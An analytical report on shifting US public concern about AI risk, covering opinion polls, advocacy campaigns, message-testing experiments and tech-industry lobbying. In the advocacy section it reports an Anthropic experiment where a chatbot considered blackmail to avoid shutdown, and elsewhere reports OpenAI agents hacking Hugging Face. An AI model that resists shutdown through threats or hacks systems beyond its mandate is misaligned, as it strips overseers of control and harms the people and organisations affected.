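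Concern about extinction has clearly grown among American liberals since 2023, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61% of liberals were concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Much of the rise among liberals probably came after late 2024, when only 36% of all Americans were concerned, but it could have come at any time in the following two years. Coxon's post may have contributed, but a warning that affected everyone in the same way would have raised concern among conservatives too.

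YouGov claimed in the headline of its report on the *Economist* poll of 18 to 21 September that concerns were rising quickly. A growing reaction to the warnings could explain this, but Gallup had already found a rise in perceived harm before Coxon resigned. Reports of AI agents behaving unexpectedly also appeared in the summer of 2026, so even a sharp rise in concern between August and late September would have had several possible causes.

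British opinion provides a rough check on whether hostility to data centres was necessary for worry about AI to grow. After the same week of warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in Britain, while Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) described strong opposition to data centres as "uniquely American" at the time. If both are right, worry about AI can grow without a backlash against data centres. However, the British worry may have begun to grow before September. YouGov had also already found in 2025 that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, which left limited room for an increase.

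### The August 2026 dispute

Three weeks before Coxon resigned, people in the industry were already arguing about whether warnings had turned the public against AI. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that on the *All-In* podcast the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of fuelling the public's negative view of AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres. Baker feared this would hurt AI companies and American leadership in AI, and wanted Amodei to present a more positive picture.

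David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI adviser, shared Baker's hostility to Amodei's approach but instead accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that would favour Anthropic. This accusation concerns the purpose of the warnings and could be true even if they had no effect on public opinion.

Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a serious problem, but denied that warnings were the main cause. In the post that Willison reproduces, he blamed a "crisis of trust" that went back decades. He argued that people would dismiss an advertisement saying AI will cure cancer, and that only curing it would change their minds. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei considered his own essays balanced and complained that short clips on social media made him sound gloomier than he was. Both men had something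 at stake. Baker is an investor worried about the business effects of bad publicity, and Amodei was defending his own conduct while his company prepared to sell shares to the public.

The two accounts lead to different predictions, although neither man set them out in this form.

| What to examine | If executives' warnings caused the backlash | If distrust caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opinion worsens soon after prominent warnings | Opinion worsens when trust falls or distrustful people find a new grievance |
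| Who is most negative | People who heard the warnings and believed them | People who distrust companies and government |
| Which harms worry people | The ones executives talk about, such as job loss and extinction | Anything companies might impose on ordinary people, including higher bills |
| Effect of positive messages | Opinion improves | Little changes until people see real benefits |

The timing gives Baker's account little support. Polls show little change in general opinion after the most widely seen warnings. In the repeat interviews by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), opposition to data centres grew without a matching rise in pessimism about AI, so new warnings are unlikely to have driven it by making people more afraid of the technology. Earlier warnings could still have created unease that local disputes later turned into opposition. Amodei's account does not explain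 the timing much better, because surveys show no general collapse in trust. However, a grievance such as rising bills could have provoked people who had been distrustful for years.

Most polls don't include the information needed to check who is most negative. In the Public First poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. This result shows that many people take the warnings seriously, as Baker's account requires. It also shows that distrust has limits, although people can believe that an executive is sincerely worried and still not trust the company. A stronger test would measure trust beforehand and compare the change in opinion among people who believed the warnings with the change among those who dismissed them.

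Distrust of AI companies is common outside the United States too. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons disliked the leading companies. That fits Amodei's view that the problem goes beyond any one executive's messaging. But if Public First is right that opposition to data centres is mainly American, dislike of the companies is not enough to cause it.

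The harms that worry people give each account some support. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Amodei had prominently predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, before softening his message. People may have believed him, or they may have drawn the same conclusion from layoffs and their own experience of AI. Concerns about power bills and data centres are harder to attribute to his warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* lists both, along with lost jobs and deepfakes, as the main subjects of the backlash before Coxon resigned. Baker's account therefore explains pessimism about jobs better than it explains opposition to data centres, the backlash he was complaining about.

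Only experiments can show what a more positive message would do. The experiment with mock news articles gives Baker some support, since good news improved Americans' opinion of AI a little and bad news worsened it more. However, the participants read what looked like journalism, while Amodei's prediction was about advertising by AI companies. People who distrust a company may react quite differently when they know it paid for the message. Researchers could test this by showing randomly chosen groups the same hopeful text, with each group told that it came from a different source, such as a newspaper, a university or an AI company.

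## Advocacy campaigns and tests of their messages

Several organisations work full time to make the public more concerned about AI. Their campaigns can explain a rise in concern only if they reached a large part of the public before opinion changed and their messages can change people's minds.

### What advocates do and who pays for it

For about a decade, people worried about catastrophic risks from AI mostly tried to persuade elites. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to persuade leading institutions to take existential risk seriously. The money helped people who shared this concern get jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. The open letters of 2023 drew much more public attention, but they also depended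 on famous signatories and news coverage.

Advocates now address the public more directly. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Soares also makes this case in public talks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. He has appeared in a widely shared video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for the documentary *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has gathered support for a declaration of policy priorities from figures as politically different as Sanders and the Trump ally Steve Bannon.

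The newest method is to pay people with an existing online audience. The Future of Life Institute funded 30 media projects in roughly a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required the experienced creators it supported to devote 60% of their posts to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

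Presenters who accept sponsorship don't necessarily agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, the presenter behind *SciShow*, said he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill people was silly, although he took the argument seriously. Some of the sponsored videos discuss how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave, rather than extinction.

Much of the organised protest about AI comes from local groups that oppose data centres, and many of their members may never have heard of the organisations in Berkeley.

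### The charge that advocates manufactured the alarm

David Sacks has blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Election groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump make a similar accusation, and add that the advocates want regulation that would favour Anthropic. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, did invest early in Anthropic.

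Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's approach to safety, denied to The Philadelphia Inquirer that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. He conceded that many in the movement may be too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. His reply is about motives, and even well-meaning advocates could frighten the public more than the evidence justifies.

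Some campaigners choose frightening words for their effect on an audience. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a genuine detail deep in the company's research paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

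Whether such videos changed national opinion depends partly on how many people saw them. The trailer, Spartz's video and ControlAI's two paid collaborations together had about 19 million views. The United States has roughly 267 million adults, so if every view had come from a different American adult, the videos would have reached 7% of them. One in seven of those viewers would then have had to become concerned to raise the national figure by one percentage point. Many views came from other countries or from people watching twice, so the real effect of these four videos was probably smaller. The movement's total audience is larger, since these videos are only examples.

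The timing is a bigger problem for the accusation, because the paid collaborations and the Future of Life Institute's media programme began in 2025, two years after the national rise in concern. They could have contributed to the later rise among young adults, who probably watch more online video than older adults. But half of that rise had happened by June 2025, when the institute's programme was less than six months old.

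The public's main worries also differ from the ones the movement has promoted most. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk below job losses and damage to human relationships. If the movement had manufactured the public's fears, extinction should have ranked higher. This argument will become less useful because campaigners now increasingly talk about jobs and children too.

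Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has blamed "doomers" for an attack in which someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An online account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Even if the book influenced the attacker, one person's behaviour doesn't show how it influenced everyone else. Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, argues that the money on both sides has led policymakers to treat AI safety as a camp to join or oppose, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

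### Jobs and children against extinction

The Seismic Foundation has also tested which messages people find most compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

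Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and respondents tended to reject messages on the other three themes, with existential risk last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

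Forcing people to choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one, because many people would rate everything as very worrying. But the scores are only relative. If a message about jobs would raise everyone's concern by 10 points and a message about extinction would raise it by 8, respondents might choose the jobs message every time, making the extinction message look ineffective. Without a comparison group that saw no messages, the test can't show whether any of the 18 changed anyone's mind.

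Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One of the mental health messages, about a person whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, scored so poorly that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Respondents chose the other two as best about as often as worst. Different messages about extinction might also have scored better.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages ranked low: people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test measured only which messages people preferred. Extinction messages can still have an effect despite their low ranking, since Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk raised people's estimates of that risk.

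The test was meant to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but it did not require anyone to do either. In the foundation's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs may therefore be the most compelling of the 18 and still lead few people to contact Congress.

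### Tests by groups with other aims

A test can only find the best message among those its sponsor chose to include. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* showed American voters random pairs of problems with data centres and asked which concerned them more. Voters chose higher utility costs in 64% of the pairs that included it, compared with 50% for an average problem. The Center for American Progress' *CAP Message Testing on Utilities Prices and Data Centers* also found that messages about energy costs did best, along with calls to regulate utility companies and make data centres pay their fair share. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy and the Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank. Both were testing arguments about electricity, so their results don't show whether voters would put bills ahead of lost jobs or harm to children.

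A poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group concerned with AI safety, suggests that safety rules could reduce opposition to data centres. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 57% would keep out a local data centre that came with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if safety rules were attached. The difference is large, but the institute changed the proposal as well as the argument for it. People may prefer almost any project that comes with promises. To show that their objections are about AI, the institute would need to compare safety rules with another promise, such as a guarantee of lower bills.

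### Fear and hope

An experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford tested whether messages about AI catastrophe change opinion. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, including a control group that received no message. The other three groups read articles that described rapid progress in AI and the danger that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One article focused on the danger alone, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

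The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Of the people who read it, 9% gave existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. With about 300 people in each group, this difference has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fearful article also did most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

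Compared with the control group, all three articles raised average support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised it most, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading about catastrophic risk increases support for regulation, but much weaker evidence that hopeful messages work better than frightening ones.

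Readers' answers about their feelings suggest why hope might help. Those who felt more fear supported regulation more, but so did those who believed regulation would be effective, and that belief was stronger among readers of the hopeful article. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. However, the student randomised only the articles and used just one for each mood, so other differences between the texts could also explain the results. The study also tested many outcomes without firm predictions, which makes it more likely that some of the smaller findings are due to chance.

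*UK Compass*, a British study, compared five messages about AI policy among 2,774 adults. It suggests that messages offering a positive vision need to say who will deliver it and how. Those that didn't did well at first but lost their appeal when people thought them over, and they also divided people along party lines.

Alarming texts seem to change opinion on some questions and not others. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic and other major harms from AI. The study reports Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the data are if opinion changed than if it did not. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's effect on society and 37 for less confidence in safety testing. The result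 was inconclusive for fear of losing control of AI, the concern closest to what most campaigners want people to worry about. Views on whether AI would replace human workers probably changed little or not at all.

The change in confidence in safety testing is less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. The questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set drew more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The result for the question about society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

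Critics often complain that advocates and AI companies describe software as though it were human. Hou and colleagues tested the effect of such language on 718 other participants, who read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Some versions contained phrases about how AI systems "think and make the decisions they do", while others described patterns and mechanisms. The wording made little difference to readers' opinions. Human-like language may still affect opinions over years of exposure, but in a single sitting a text's content seems to matter more than its style.

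Stories about particular victims may be more effective than statistics. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Concern rose after every story, and rose more when readers could identify an individual victim. This may help explain why messages about children do well, because campaigners can describe a real child and family, which they can't do for human extinction.

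### Whether the messenger matters

The dispute between Baker and Amodei raised the question of whether people respond to a message or to the person who delivers it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested the effects of both in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Participants read a short text about how AI could save energy, one about how much energy it consumes, or nothing. Each text named a scientist as its source for some participants and a journalist for others.

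Participants rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive). The control group's average was +8.5. The average was 20.5 points higher among people who read the positive text and 29.4 points lower among those who read the negative one. The negative text also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, while the positive text had no significant effect on that rating. As in the experiment with long articles about benefits and risks, bad news affected people's overall view of AI more than good news did.

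Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less. On another scale from −100 to +100, it averaged 41.7 in the control group and was 5.4 points higher after the negative text, less than a fifth of the effect on environmental beliefs. The difference is barely statistically significant, and only because the researchers had predicted its direction in advance, which allows a less strict test.

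The text had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist. For example, the negative text lowered the environmental rating by 28.4 points when a scientist delivered it and by 30.4 when a journalist did. But both are ordinary sources of information about technology, so the result can't be extended to a company that sells AI or an activist trying to change the reader's mind.

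Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that some messengers do matter. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

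For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face that summer. Most participants had not heard of the hack, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, dangers that had seemed like conjecture in July became believable, and the new material had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants also began to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, perhaps because the new script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

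This supports the suggestion that incidents make warnings easier to believe, but it is not a controlled comparison, because Engagious changed several parts of the script between rounds. For instance, it replaced the argument that AI makes people stupider, which AI users did not accept about themselves, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. The summary also gives no scores, number of participants or sponsor. A test would isolate the incident's effect if it measured the same people's views of catastrophe with and without the incident, or assigned the two versions at random.

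Participants supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and an emergency off switch. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that the government could enforce them. Campaigners may therefore not need to convince people of existential risk to gain support for these policies. A script promising enormous benefits from AI did badly in the same groups, partly because participants did not believe its claims about health, food and the economy.

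### Why the tests seem to disagree

Extinction ranked last in the Seismic Foundation's test, but in the Oxford experiment, an article about catastrophe made people more worried and more supportive of regulation. These results are compatible because the studies compared different things and measured different outcomes.

| Test | People | What it compared | What it measured | Who ran or funded it |
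|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | 18 messages with each other | Which message was most compelling | Seismic Foundation and partners |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 | Three articles and a control group | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions | Lightspeed Grants, a fund for work on existential risk |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 | Views before and after reading | Beliefs about AI's effects and safety testing | US and South Korean public research funds |
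| Brodeur and colleagues | 2,142 | Four texts and a control group | Environmental beliefs, policy support, product choices | A Canadian public research council |
| Engagious | Not stated | Two versions of a script | Reactions while listening | Not stated |

A message that works less well than other messages can still work better than no message. It can also affect one outcome strongly and another weakly. Brodeur and colleagues found a large change in what people believed about energy use and a small change in support for regulation. In the Oxford experiment, people who read the fearful or hopeful article said they were more likely to look for information about AI risk or discuss it, but the effects were fairly small, and these were only intentions.

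Action is harder to produce than any of these. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, fewer people signed than had promised to. Acting takes time, and people may think their signature won't matter or that other problems are more urgent. Many voters in The Argument's poll feared extinction but gave priority to other issues. Another frightening message might confirm what they already believe without giving them a reason to act.

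### What a Harvard talk can show

On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a talk based on his book to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard science educator who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 attendees who completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

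Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table breaks down the change by how much people said they had already heard about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
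|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as one would expect if the arguments persuade people who haven't heard them before. The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

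However, the audience was already unusually concerned about AI. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it began, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll of 1,001 voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience's average estimate of the danger was also about three times the 16.2% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, although that survey did not ask researchers to assume unimpeded development.

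Even the newcomers were a selected group. Their estimates before the talk were similar to those of people who knew the subject well, so they were probably already receptive to the idea. People who find it absurd would not have come, and the same talk might have left them unmoved or more sceptical. The results therefore apply to people who wanted to hear the argument, and are of little use for predicting how the general public would respond.

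Dropout could also have affected the result, since 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. If none of those 40 had changed their minds, the average rise among all 129 would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, they would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points on average, which seems unlikely. A more serious weakness is that people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think is expected, even anonymously. The study also had no comparison group and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, but Soares gave the talk that the two of them were evaluating.

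### From tests to real campaigns

All of these tests took place in surveys, focus groups or a lecture hall, where people had agreed to pay attention. In the Oxford experiment, the fearful article raised the share of people giving the highest risk rating by 7 percentage points. To raise the national share by 1 point with the same article, campaigners would have to get one in seven American adults, about 38 million people, to read it properly. That is over 20 times the audience of the sponsored *SciShow* episode, and the effect would probably start to fade within weeks.

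Search data roughly measure how the public responded to earlier campaigns. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the open letters of 2023 and the international AI safety summit in Britain that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose sharply after journalists reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. This suggests that the reports made people more curious about regulation than the organised warnings had. But search data often show popularity relative to a peak, so "close to zero" may only mean much lower than in August 2025. People can also become worried without searching for anything.

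The Annenberg Public Policy Center's repeat interviews found that overall views of AI held steady over four months of 2026, while the movement was paying creators. If the campaigns made people more pessimistic in those months, the effect was probably too small to detect, or something else offset it. The question did not mention extinction, so the campaigns could have increased fear of it without affecting the answers.

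Campaigns on other subjects have succeeded. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945, and point to films such as *The Day After* (1983), about nuclear war, and *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), about climate change. However, famous successes are a biased sample, because few people remember the campaigns that failed. An interest group can also change a law without changing public opinion, by persuading legislators in private. Protest can succeed without changing public opinion too. Opponents of data centres have delayed dozens of projects, possibly by filling public meetings with people who already agreed with them.

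Advocacy groups could measure their influence better than they do. A group that buys local advertising could run a field experiment by choosing the areas at random, but it would have to poll thousands of people, and more if neighbours tend to think alike. Online videos are harder to test because anyone can watch them. A sponsor could choose release dates at random and run short polls every week, although a single video with 1.8 million views would probably change national results too little for the polls to detect.

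## Industry lobbying of legislators and officials

Lobbying is direct contact with legislators or officials meant to influence policy. Most of it happens in private, so it can't explain why the public became more worried about AI. It might help explain why government attention had fallen by early 2025 even though public concern stayed high. Showing this would require evidence that lobbyists changed what officials thought or did, not just that companies hired them.

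### How lobbying works

Lobbyists first need access, because legislators and their senior staff have time for only a few meetings a day. They can then supply information the government lacks, since AI companies know more about their own systems than officials do. They may also offer draft text, in which wording that looks technical can decide whom a law covers. For example, a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power exempts companies whose models all used less.

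Companies can also influence officials less directly. They can persuade a committee to spend its time on competition with China, which leaves less time for safety even if its members are as worried about safety as before. They can fund research that officials later rely on. A staff member who hopes for a well-paid job at an AI company may also hesitate to antagonise it.

All of these channels can change policy without changing how worried politicians are. A legislator may fear AI as much as before but vote against a safety bill after hearing that it would drive companies out of the state. Votes and laws are therefore poor measures of political concern.

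*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) examines regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups about how companies were influencing American policy. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts named most often.

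| Channel | Interviews | Examples from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that rules would cost the United States its lead over China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and supplying computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data, publicising favourable uses |
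| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to engineers or wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

The experts had often seen the process from inside, which is useful because little of it is public. However, the interviewers showed them a list of channels, so the counts partly reflect what was on the list. A channel that everyone mentions may also have less effect than one that few people notice. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but many were uneasy about how much influence the companies had.

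Experts disagreed about how much the prospect of industry jobs mattered. One expected it to matter more once AI rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Two cited Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

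Research funding is hard to trace because researchers don't always disclose it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that 5 of the 17 authors on a prominent AI policy paper, including a vice president at Meta, had industry affiliations that the paper did not disclose. Legislators who read that paper could not take the affiliations into account, though the finding doesn't show that the affiliations changed the paper's conclusions.

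### What companies spend and what they disclose

Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, added up American lobbying reports in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Eleven large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Six of the companies paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, including 111 for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 86 for Meta. The table shows what those six spent.

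| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most on lobbying in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. Specialist AI companies spend less, but their budgets are growing faster. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department to discuss subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

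Estimates of lobbying spending vary even when they come from the same public records. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. Double counting might explain the gap, because a company's own report normally includes its payments to outside lobbying firms, and those firms report the same fees again.

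American lobbying reports give one total for all subjects, so they don't show exactly how much of Meta's lobbying budget went to AI and how much to, say, children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but any such figure depends on how analysts treat reports that list several subjects. The reports list the chambers and agencies that lobbyists contacted but not the individual officials, and lobbyists needn't disclose what they asked for. The reports also leave out lobbying of state governments, most advertising and research grants, and the work of advisers who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client. Donations to super PACs, the election committees listed in Axios' *The AI influence network's power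 players*, appear in separate records.

LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found that the 23 technology companies and associations with the largest EU lobbying budgets declared €73 million a year, 58% more than in 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) gives a total of €151 million for the whole digital industry in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. The European register isn't legally binding, and LobbyControl, which campaigns for stricter rules, says much of the data is inaccurate. Some organisations probably declare too little, and at least 16 declared implausibly large amounts.

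Lobbying spending has risen almost continuously, while American government attention to AI risk fell and then returned, so total spending can't explain both changes. Government attention may also increase spending, because companies hire more lobbyists when new rules threaten them. By October 2026, members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to POGO, and about half aimed to reduce harms.

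### Whether money buys results

Research on other subjects suggests that the richer side often loses. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for four years and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. The researchers chose the issues at random, so the result doesn't depend on famous scandals. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues explain that rich and poor groups usually worked together on each side, so resources partly balanced out.

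Lobbying can still be harmful. According to a review by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Baumgartner and colleagues also found that money secures a place in the debate, while issues affecting the poor hardly reach Congress. Their study began with issues that someone was already lobbying on, so it couldn't detect cases in which companies kept a subject off the agenda. That limit matters for AI because Wei's experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other channel.

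A well-known study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page seems to contradict this result. They found that the positions of powerful interest groups predicted policy outcomes better than the public's preferences did. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the two findings may be compatible. Spending more on one dispute may make little difference even if a small group of very powerful organisations has an advantage across hundreds of disputes. Gilens and Page's comparison also can't show that the groups caused the outcomes, because politicians may simply agree with them.

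Baumgartner and colleagues found a very strong bias towards existing policy, which may be the most useful finding for AI. The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI, so a company that wanted no new rules got what it wanted whenever Congress did nothing, whether or not it employed lobbyists. Companies that wanted Congress to override state laws had to overcome this bias.

There is stronger evidence that money buys access. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to request meetings with local supporters about a bill to ban a chemical. All the supporters were campaign donors. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email that described the supporters as donors. The other 127 received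 the same email, but with the supporters described as constituents.

| Who agreed to meet | Told "donors" | Told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The people donors met were more powerful, but donors did not get more meetings. The differences in the first two rows are unlikely to be due to chance, although the first compares 8 offices with 3, so its exact size is uncertain. The email didn't say that the supporters had given to that particular member, and a company whose executives donate large sums might get an even better response. The experiment provides little evidence about policy, because only nine members added their names to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups.

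Donors' advantage may be limited to things that officials have to ration, such as time for meetings. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to American municipalities and found no evidence that donors got better treatment. Officials are legally required to answer such requests, whereas members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

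### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training an AI model to test it for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut it down. Companies lobbied on the bill, and so did one of its official sponsors, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement the year before.

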